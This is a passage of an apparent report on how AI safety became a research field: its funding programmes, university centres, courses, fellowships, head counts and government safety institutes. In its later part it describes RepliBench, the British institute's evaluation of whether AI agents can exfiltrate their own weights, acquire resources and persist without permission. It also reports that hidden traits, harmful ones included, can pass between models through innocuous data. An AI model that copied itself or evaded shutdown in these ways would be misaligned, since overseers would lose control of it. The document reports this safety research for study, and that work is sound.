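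At least one later award was closer to current AI safety research. In *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, Adams (2024) reported in September 2024 that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois had received $800,000 to monitor, improve and certify foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The date suggests they applied at the January 2024 deadline. If NSF kept to its $20 million, it had about $9.1 million left for that second round.

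NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme has not had a third round, and its web page is now marked "Archived". Some projects may run until 2028, so laboratories are still spending the money, but researchers can no longer apply for it. NSF does pay for related work in other ways. It gave Northeastern University $9 million, nearly half the size of the whole safety programme, for a platform that lets academics inspect the internal computations of large language models.

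### The programmes of 2019

In March 2019, NSF and Amazon announced a grant programme called Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, to which each promised up to $10 million over three years. NSF ran the competition, and more than 30 projects received money in three yearly rounds, the last announced in early 2022. Like the safety programme, it then stopped taking applications. In April 2025, NSF began cancelling grants that it considered to be about diversity, equity and inclusion, a category that overlaps with much fairness research.

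DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the robustness programme. It started Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 because an enemy who can fool an image classifier can also fool a military drone. It chose teams of companies and universities, including one led by Intel and Georgia Tech, and asked for defences that work against broad classes of attack. Most earlier defences had protected a model against one attack but failed against others. Part of the programme was therefore devoted to testing, and its researchers released Armory, a shared testbed for attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of real places containing printed patches designed to fool object detectors.

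GARD ended in 2024, when DARPA began passing the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DARPA followed it with SABER, which assesses how well military AI systems withstand attack in the field. Robustness researchers thus had a sponsor that could use their results and had a reason to keep funding them. Neither NSF programme had such a sponsor, because NSF funds research to advance knowledge in general and doesn't operate robots or lending systems itself.

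| | Fairness in AI | GARD | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2019 | 2019 | 2023 |
| Sponsors | NSF and Amazon | DARPA | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| Sum | Up to $20 million over three years | $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year alone | $20 million planned over two years |
| Awards | More than 30 projects | Contracts with several teams | 11 projects in the first round, at least one more in 2024 |
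| What followed | No further rounds | Transfer to a Pentagon office, then SABER | Archived; AI Forge covers some of the same ground |

The two NSF programmes are close in size. Each gave a young field its first public grant competition but did not last, so its opening year is a poor guide to how secure the field's funding was afterwards.

### The private partners

Both NSF programmes had a private co-funder, and both drew criticism for it, though not of the same kind.

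Amazon was paying for research into a problem with its own products. Two months before the fairness programme opened, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had published an audit in which Amazon's face analysis software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 31% of the time. Amazon disputed the test. That May, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler criticised the company's partnership with NSF in the *Nature* essay *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*. Amazon took no part in choosing the projects, but Benkler thought NSF was still lending the company the legitimacy of public science in return for very little, since the $7.6 million planned for the first round equalled about 0.03% of Amazon's research spending in 2018. He argued that publicly funded research should counterbalance research paid for by industry.

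Open Philanthropy sells no AI systems, but it has connections with companies that do, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. Critics mostly objected to its general influence and said less about the NSF programme. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that wealthy donors from the effective altruism movement were promoting speculative dangers at the expense of harms already happening. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had paid to place staff in congressional offices and federal agencies, and quoted people who made a similar complaint.

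NSF limited the donors' influence over the awards. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and read anonymized reviewer comments, and they would receive the finished project reports, but NSF made the award decisions. The donors' employees could not join a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

These rules keep donors from influencing which projects are chosen, but not which subject is funded. A donor who spends a year negotiating with an agency can influence what the agency asks for, and reviewers don't see those negotiations. The results in this case give the critics little support, though. Open Philanthropy made its grant under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI, but NSF's reviewers spent most of the first round on robots, vehicles and power systems. If anything, the donors got less of what they cared about than if they had made a grant themselves. They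 may have accepted this because their $5 million apparently brought in $15 million of public money.

### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026. They developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. DARPA (2026) traces the programme to a line in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead work on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its behaviour), AI control (keeping a system within set limits and gathering evidence that it stays there) and adversarial robustness. NSF had excluded adversarial robustness from its safety programme three years earlier.

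DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues for public funding on the grounds that companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial use. This argument is more convincing for attacks by a hostile army than for interpretability, because several leading AI companies already employ interpretability research teams.

Companies also have much more say than Amazon or Open Philanthropy had. The programme's list of 15 research challenges came from a DARPA workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from defence, intelligence and other agencies. A forum of universities, companies and government bodies is to fund, guide and manage the projects. In the NSF programmes, outside experts scored each proposal and an NSF officer recommended the winners. In AI Forge, a Governing Council shortlists teams from short written abstracts, hears them at a "Pitch Day"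 and makes the final choice.

The awards are short. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), by Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, describes projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. According to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the contractor that runs the programme's website, the first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads, for 12 months. Computing costs are additional. Twelve months is long enough to build and demonstrate a tool, but an American doctorate takes about five years, and a professor who takes on a student needs to know where the money will come from after the first year. DARPA also plans to revise the challenges every six months, which may keep the research current but makes the programme harder to plan around.

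Each university may submit one abstract per cycle. This limit probably spreads AI safety research to universities that have never worked on it, because a small state university can submit as many abstracts as Berkeley, where safety researchers must first compete with one another for the single place. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and teams are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licences.

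DARPA's *AI Forge* reports that its request for information drew nearly 130 responses in three weeks. By August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* confirms that the first cycle has closed to applications, but DARPA and NSF have not announced any winners. AI Forge is evidence of official intent and of demand from universities, but it has yet to produce any research.

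The challenges for the second cycle are closer to alignment than those for the first. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine, including how to control AI systems that do research on their own and how to verify scientific results from systems that know more than any human expert. Safety researchers call the second problem scalable oversight. It was hypothetical when they first raised it, and the Pentagon now wants universities to work on it.

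AI Forge has a different purpose from the 2023 programme. NSF expects it to speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies, and an NSF official said it would advance AI capabilities for national security. The people who reposted Marge's letter for AI safety researchers welcomed the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. Others in the field may be less pleased if better safety tools mainly lead an army to deploy AI sooner.

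### Britain and Canada

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the only large public programme with alignment in its name, the Alignment Project. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. The first partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the charity Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the fund to about £27 million, and the institute announced a first set of 60 projects in eight countries. The institute sought mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists, so the grants could bring in people who had never thought of themselves as working on AI.

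Benkler's objection is stronger here than it was against Amazon in 2019, because OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to pay for research on whether anyone can control the products they are building. But academics need access to powerful models and a great deal of computing, and few organisations other than AI companies can supply both.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside a larger budget, £59 million, for a narrower idea. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims at mathematical guarantees for AI systems in particular settings, such as balancing an electricity grid. Experts and AI tools first build a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid responds to each action. They then write a specification of the outcomes they will accept, such as keeping the chance of a blackout below a stated level. Finally, a verifier checks a proof that the AI's actions will meet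 the specification if the world model is right. People need to trust only the proof and the simpler program that checks it, so the AI that proposes the actions can be too complicated to understand.

The condition about the world model is the weak point, because a proof about a simplified grid gives no protection against something the model leaves out, such as a cyberattack on the sensors. NSF had dealt with the same difficulty by making applicants list their assumptions. Listing them is much easier for a power grid than for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, and most of what worries alignment researchers involves systems more like the chatbot.

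Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute in November 2024, an average of only C$10 million a year. Some of it pays for university research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the rest supports the institute's other work, so the grants are worth a good deal less than the total.

### Adding up the money

A ledger published in 2026 lists 79 itemized grants for AI safety, worth about $764 million in total. Its compiler concluded that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023.

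| Source of money in the ledger | Total | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | About $415 million | Open Philanthropy, $177 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $144 million |
| Governments | About $339 million | UK AI Security Institute, $159 million; ARIA, $74 million; Canada, $36.5 million |
| Companies | About $9 million | AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |

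Philanthropy is still ahead over the whole period. The claim about 2023 concerns recent years, and the totals seem to support it only if they include the £100 million (about $125 million) with which Britain set up what became its AI Security Institute. That money is a budget for civil servants and computers, not a research grant like NSF's awards. The Canadian entry has the same problem. The ledger has about $577 million from 2022 onwards, roughly $339 million of it from governments. Without the British money, the government total falls to about $214 million, slightly less than the $238 million from everyone else.

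The figure for Open Philanthropy is also too low because it includes only the $177 million in grants that the compiler could itemize, while the funder's published yearly totals add up to about $304 million. Using the larger figure would put philanthropy further ahead. The safer conclusion is that governments paid almost nothing before 2023 and became one of the two main sources of money within about three years.

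The ledger's coverage is uneven too. The compiler searched recent years far more thoroughly than early ones, which exaggerates growth, and some entries are announced budgets that may not have been fully spent. The ledger lists only about $1 million for interpretability. Good Ventures' grant to Harvard would account for nearly all of that, and NSF's $9 million for Northeastern is nine times as much. So the overall total is a rough minimum, and the breakdown by subject is unreliable.

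The $764 million also excludes spending inside companies, which is a more serious gap for judging the size of the field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety researchers and give them computing power that no university could afford. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies also pay for fairness and robustness research internally, and nobody seems to have compiled a comparable record of funding for either field. The three fields can therefore be compared by when they first received public grants and roughly how large those first programmes were, but not by their total funding.

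## University centres, courses, textbooks and the number of people

Universities took up AI safety early but on a small scale. Oxford had an institute partly devoted to it in 2005, and Berkeley opened a centre in 2016. Most of the university groups on current lists of the field still consist of one professor and a handful of students. The first comprehensive textbook came out in 2024. Most newcomers probably train outside universities, in free online courses and fellowships that last a few months. Estimates of how many people work on AI safety full time range from about 1,100 to 3,000.

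### Centres and single-professor groups

A professor can start a group by naming it and recruiting two or three doctoral students, but the group usually lasts only as long as the professor stays. A centre with several professors and its own staff can continue without its founder.

| Centre or group | Started | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Centre, closed in 2024 |
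| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Centre, with AI as one of several risks |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | 2016 | Centre for alignment |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2016 | Centre for AI and society in general |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 2018 | Centre, mostly engineering |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT | 2021 | One professor's group |
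| Alignment Research Group, New York University | 2022 | One professor's group, closed in 2024 |
| Yaodong Yang's group, Peking University | 2022 | One professor's group |

CHAI, at Berkeley, is the clearest example of a university centre for alignment. Its founder is Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, and its main early donor was Open Philanthropy. Russell argued for a form of reward learning in which the machine starts out unsure of what people want. Such a machine has a reason to let somebody switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted. Russell and his colleagues hold ordinary Berkeley professorships, so they would keep their jobs if donors stopped funding the centre.

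Professors at Stanford's centre mostly study how to test or prove the safety of systems such as aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, so its focus is closer to that of NSF's 2023 grant programme than to CHAI's. The Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge has an even broader focus. One of its researchers guessed that about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very powerful AI.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell earned his doctorate at Berkeley, with Russell among his supervisors, before he started the group at MIT. Mullins described specialties spreading in this way, with students from one cluster founding the next. Yang's group is one of the few in China on English-language lists of the field.

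Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. The Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and later declined to renew the remaining researchers' contracts. After 19 years, the institute still depended on posts that the university could let lapse. Some of its work continued at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute in 2018, became independent in 2021 and now has about 40 staff.

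The group at New York University lasted only two years, and its founder, Samuel Bowman, went to Anthropic. Cambridge also lost its group when David Krueger left for Montreal. Academics in every subject move between universities, but alignment researchers have an unusually strong reason to leave for a company, because companies have the most capable models as well as more money.

University centres for fairness and robustness research aren't much more secure than those for AI safety. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, opened at New York University in 2017 and later left to become independent. In 2018 NSF funded a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a five-year project led by Penn State and spread over several universities. Most people in both fields work in ordinary departments of computer science, law or information science. AI safety had its own centres sooner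 than either field, probably because donors were willing to pay for them before many departments would have hired AI safety researchers.

### Doctoral programmes and courses

Britain has gone furthest in training doctoral students in groups. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, pays for centres for doctoral training, which admit a new set of students each year and teach them together. King's College London and Imperial College opened the centre for Safe and Trusted AI in 2019. It concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules that people can inspect. York's SAINTS centre, which admitted its first students in 2024, teaches safety assurance, which is the work of building and maintaining the case that a system is safe throughout its working life.

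Neither centre focuses mainly on alignment. A student at York might ask what evidence a hospital needs before it lets a machine recommend doses, and whether that evidence still holds after a software update. A student could perhaps study deception in language models at either centre, but would need a supervisor with that interest, as at any American university.

For-credit courses began at about the same time in all three fields. Berkeley and Princeton offered graduate courses on fairness in machine learning in autumn 2017. A year later, Andrew Critch and Russell taught a Berkeley course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence, and in 2019 the University of Washington offered one on robustness. These were seminars for people already doing research. AI safety courses for a wider group of students came later, first Stanford's introductory CS120 and then Harvard's CS 2881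 in autumn 2025.

Boaz Barak, the theoretical computer scientist who taught the Harvard course, was also working at OpenAI. He covered how companies train language models, how attackers get round their safeguards, how developers specify the behaviour they want and how AI may affect the economy. A fair amount of this would not have suited the 2018 Berkeley seminar, when such systems were still hypothetical. The change helps explain why universities were slow to offer a standard course, since a lecturer who wrote one in 2019 would have had to rewrite most of it by 2023.

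### Whether the textbooks agree

Fairness students had a textbook well before AI safety students did. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan began putting chapters of *Fairness and Machine Learning* online in 2018, and MIT Press printed the book in 2023. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* online and in print in 2024. The printed editions came out one year apart, but lecturers could assign chapters of the fairness book about six years before the safety book was available.

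In robustness, Zico Kolter and Aleksander Madry gave a tutorial at NeurIPS in 2018 and put detailed notes with working code online. Cambridge University Press published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Anthony Joseph and three co-authors, in 2019. Pin-Yu Chen and Cho-Jui Hsieh's *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning* followed in 2022.

Kolter and Madry could arrange nearly all of their subject around one formula:

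min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input and y for its correct answer. The attacker adds a change δ, no larger than ε, to the input, and L measures the resulting error. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the allowed change that causes the largest error. The engineer solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep the average error low despite that change. Research on attacks is about the inner problem and research on defences is about the outer one, so a student who understands the formula can tell which problem most papers from those years address.

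Everyone who studies fairness learns a small set of competing definitions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan present three. Independence is another name for statistical parity, the rule that Dwork and colleagues found inadequate. Separation requires the same error rates in each group. Sufficiency requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group.

Suppose that a court uses a tool to flag likely reoffenders in two groups of 100 people, and that 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of reoffenders and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else, so separation holds. In the first group it flags 40 reoffenders and 10 others, so 80% of its flags are correct. In the second it flags 16 reoffenders and 16 others, so only half are correct, and sufficiency fails. When the groups differ like this, no tool that makes such mistakes can satisfy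 both rules, and the choice between them is moral and legal. The book therefore goes on to cover causality and American discrimination law.

AI safety textbooks agree much more about the dangers than about the methods. Hendrycks's eight-chapter textbook and the *AI Safety Atlas*, a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), both explain how current AI works, what could go wrong through misuse or loss of control, and what governments might do. But Hendrycks gives whole chapters to safety engineering, complex systems, moral philosophy and why companies and states race each other, while alignment gets part of one chapter on individual systems.

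The *Atlas* spends far more of its length on alignment, with separate chapters on badly specified objectives, goals that generalise wrongly, scalable oversight and interpretability. In one example of wrong generalisation, an agent trained only on video game levels with the coin at the far right may learn to run right and ignore a coin placed anywhere else. To teach this problem further, Hendrycks would turn to the wider organisation that built the agent, while the *Atlas* would cover the training process in more detail.

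AI safety therefore has a core list of topics but not yet a core method comparable to robustness's formula or fairness's definitions. This may be a sign of immaturity, or the subject may resemble public health, which also draws on several disciplines and has no central equation. A general textbook may be better evidence of acceptance, since many more students will read it than will read a specialist book. In the 2020 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Peter Norvig told beginners that giving a machine a fixed objective was the wrong model for the field, and they included a chapter covering ethics and safety.

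### Training outside universities

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses, grew out of reading groups at Cambridge in 2021. According to its *About us* page, its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022. BlueDot trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and has now trained more than 10,000 in total, including students of biosecurity. Participants meet in small cohorts over several weeks or complete a course in one intensive week. A course takes 25 to 40 hours, about as long as the lectures in a one-term university module.

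BlueDot Impact reports that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. An earlier follow-up of its 2022 alignment course found that the share of participants working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. Neither figure measures the effect of the teaching, because people often sign up when they are already planning to change career, and some would have done so without the course. Still, if a tenth of the 10,000 people who have taken BlueDot's courses now work on AI safety, they would number about as many as the entire field in 2025, according to the best-known head count.

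The fellowships are much smaller and harder to get into. The best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs each fellow with a mentor from a company, non-profit or government institute. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks, in Berkeley, London or online, and offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. MATS then announced a 10-week autumn programme as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

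In MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the staff set out how they chose the summer 2026 cohort. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first screening by a language model. Language models then graded the remaining applications against written criteria. For the largest track, empirical research, the score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

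Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical execution mark, and software engineering and mathematics made up the rest. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. An applicant from a distant field with otherwise perfect marks would therefore get 80% of the maximum. Across all tracks, 804 people got through to the mentors, who ranked 189 of them, and 126 people, or 5.7% of those who applied, received offers.

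MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no background in machine learning. They can still get in under the scoring, but it is hard. A physicist, for example, loses marks for distance from the subject and probably also for lack of practice in machine learning engineering.

MATS says in its latest call for applications that it has trained more than 500 researchers, and that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded a start-up in the area. Results soon after a cohort ends are more mixed. MATS reported that in December 2024, within five months of finishing one extended programme, 61% of the 36 scholars were working full time on AI safety. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found employment. Independent researchers often depend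 on one short grant after another, so some of the people counted as working on AI safety have insecure funding.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies. The staff warn that successful alumni were more likely to answer. In their table, at least 83% of respondents from every cohort covered were at AI safety organisations, but their written summary gives a range starting at 50%. The staff also play down research skills as a benefit of the programme in the summary, though respondents named them most often, 32 times against 30 for a stronger CV. The survey therefore shows little more than that many alumni stayed in AI safety.

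MATS alumni have founded organisations that now employ others, which is harder to explain as an artefact of the survey. One is Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A respondent to an earlier MATS survey wrote that Apollo would not exist without the programme.

AI companies also run fellowships. In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows took a "teacher" model that favoured owls and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if both had started from the same base model. Harmful tendencies passed to the second model in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data.

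A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field projected that fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. It also found that employers struggled to hire senior researchers who could supervise the newcomers. If both are right, fellowships are producing juniors faster than the field can employ them, as universities do more slowly in many subjects. Some programmes have started to recruit senior people. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists mostly programmes that require no doctorate, but recent additions include a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals.

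### Counting the people

The most cited head count is by Stephen McAleese, who estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worked on AI safety. By 2025 his figures were about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in technical research and 500 in other work, according to his comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. The more exact totals were 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 policy, governance and advocacy organisations.

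McAleese built the count from a list of organisations. He searched the web, partly with an AI research tool, then visited each organisation's website and made an informed guess at the number of its safety staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. He fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals and estimated that technical staff were growing at 21% a year, a rate that doubles their number in a little over three and a half years.

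The growth rate is less reliable than the 2025 total. McAleese had no staff numbers for earlier years, so he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. His data therefore includes Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, the year the company began. This makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on the most serious risks in 2015, while McAleese's curve showed roughly 50, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

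Individual entries contain errors as well. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Krueger's group is listed as starting in 2016, five years before he joined the Cambridge faculty.

A researcher at CHAI objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who do AI safety research. The count leaves out a professor who works on AI safety every day but calls the work machine learning. It includes 10 people at CHAI, where the researcher estimated there were about 18. It also misses many Chinese groups. McAleese accepted the point about unlisted researchers, and he had already suspected that academic safety research was growing faster than the organisations he tracked.

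According to McAleese's list, 16 active university groups employ about 130 people, roughly a fifth of the technical total. That share is almost certainly too low. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 1,282 AI safety papers at ten conferences in 2025, about two for every technical person McAleese counted, and many of those people do not write conference papers. Much of the published research must therefore come from people not on his list.

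The count of non-technical staff, by contrast, is probably too high. It includes 15 people each at AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose work is largely about fairness, rights and public accountability. It also includes 25 at the Leverhulme Centre, a figure McAleese offered to lower after hearing how much of the centre's work was on other subjects.

Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives a second estimate of safety staff inside companies, from March 2026. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles and other public pages and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. It put Anthropic's safety staff at 119, about three times McAleese's figure of 40. Its wide definition included fellows on temporary contracts and people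 paid to hunt for software flaws. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low and declined to give their own.

McAleese counts only 85 technical people at those companies, none of them at xAI. Replacing these with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his technical total to about 900 and his overall total to about 1,400, though the two sources define safety work differently.

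Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026. In October Dewi Erwan, who runs BlueDot Impact, said that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full time on making AI go well. This was a remark in an interview and used a looser definition than McAleese's, but the figure is plausible. A year of 21% growth would raise the total from 1,400 to nearly 1,700, and academics missing from the count could add several hundred more.

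## Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff, about a sixth of the number of people McAleese counted working on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025. It is probably the largest of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems or study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and the EU and at least seven other countries had followed by the end of 2025. Fairness and robustness researchers have no comparable group of institutes, though governments began working on both subjects earlier.

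### How the institutes began

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in spring 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the taskforce permanent at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In the same week, the US Commerce Department announced its own institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards for American industry. Both governments were able to act within a year of ChatGPT's release partly because neither needed a new law.

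| Body | Announced or opened | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Science ministry |
| United States | November 2023 | NIST |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission |
| Japan | February 2024 | Government agency for information technology |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry ministry |
| South Korea | November 2024 | State electronics research institute |
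| France | January 2025 | Several existing agencies |
| India | January 2025 | Network of universities and other partners |
| Australia | November 2025 | Industry ministry |

Some of these dates do not mark the founding of a new legal body. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre, and France linked the AI work of several agencies. The EU AI Office helps to enforce the EU's AI Act and can require information from developers, whereas most of the other bodies can only request it.

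Nine countries and the EU formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have jointly tested the same models in different languages to learn whether safeguards that work in English also work in Korean or Swahili.

### The British and American bodies in late 2026

The British institute has a much larger budget than the other. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) budgeted £66 million for it in 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is half of the £240 million already planned for those four years.

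Congress allocated $10 million to the American centre for the 2026 fiscal year, out of $55 million for NIST's AI research, as members of the House noted in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. The think tank IFP gives the centre's operating budget as $15 million, which would make the British budget a little over five times as large.

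Neither body has its own statute or any regulatory power. The British institute is part of a ministry, which can be reorganised. In October 2026 the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) came from a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while the institute's website still listed DSIT as its parent.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the American centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Even so, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would help protect the centre from political influence and from closure by a hostile administration.

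The American centre also lacks a permanent head. A new director started in April 2026 but left within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director.

Both bodies test models and advise their governments, but their remits differ. The AI Security Institute says its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The American centre also has a commercial and diplomatic role. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name, it is the industry's main contact in government. It is also meant to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its safety tests concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples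 given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of human control.

### What an institute gives a research field

Government institutes offer researchers jobs that don't depend on a donor's decisions or a company's sales. Civil servants can also spend a year building a test that wouldn't interest journal editors. Some institutes fund outside researchers too, as Britain's does through the Alignment Project.

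Unreleased models are harder to access outside government institutes. In May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses every question about making a pathogen, testers learn that its refusals work but not what it could tell someone who got past them.

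This access is voluntary, and its terms can change with the government. NIST said the 2026 agreements build on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan. A developer that disliked a result could presumably cooperate less next time, which gives a testing body some reason to be tactful.

Institutes also help to define the problem by turning vague worries into tests that other people can run. A doctoral student can build on a government test without first persuading a supervisor that the worry is respectable. The British institute has publicly released its testing software, Inspect, which DSIT calls an international reference point for AI evaluations. The ministry is assessing its own product, but a shared tool does make results from different laboratories easier to compare. A government's priorities can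 also narrow a field. If official tests cover only cyberattacks and weapons, research on subtler failures of alignment may look less urgent than it is.

### How the British institute tests for self-replication

*RepliBench*, which Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the British institute published in April 2025, shows how such a test works. They wanted to know whether an AI agent could copy itself to other computers and keep running there without permission. A model that could do this would be difficult to switch off. Nobody could safely test the whole process in the real world, so they broke it into four parts:

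- getting resources, such as money or an account with a cloud computing company;
- copying the model's own weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, out of the place where its developer keeps them;
- installing and running the copy on new computers;
- keeping it running there for a long time.

They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and gave them to five leading models. A model got ten attempts at each task, and the score was the chance that at least one would succeed. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, that chance is

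1 − (1 − p)^10.

A score above 50% requires a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 when the researchers counted only the hardest version of each task. The models could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass banks' and cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

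Black and colleagues concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but that they had many of the necessary skills and were improving quickly. The scoring method makes the models look more dangerous in one respect, because it allows ten attempts, whereas a bank that catches nine forged identities may well stop the tenth. Success on separate tasks also doesn't mean success on the whole sequence. If each of four stages worked half the time, independently of the others, the full sequence would work about 6% of the time. However, a person could help the model get past the identity checks, and its main weakness would then matter much less.

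The institute kept using such tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave success rates on self-replication evaluations of 5% for models from 2023 and 60% for models from 2025. Results go out of date within months, so repeating an evaluation on each new generation of models is probably more useful than running it once. Universities are badly placed to do this because they can't count on early access to models and repeated tests seldom lead to publications.

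### New names

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the body's primary role stayed more or less the same. In December 2025 the international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

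The American centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It did so because President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order gave the new term the same legal meaning as the old one for the time being.

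### Whether AI safety lost official recognition

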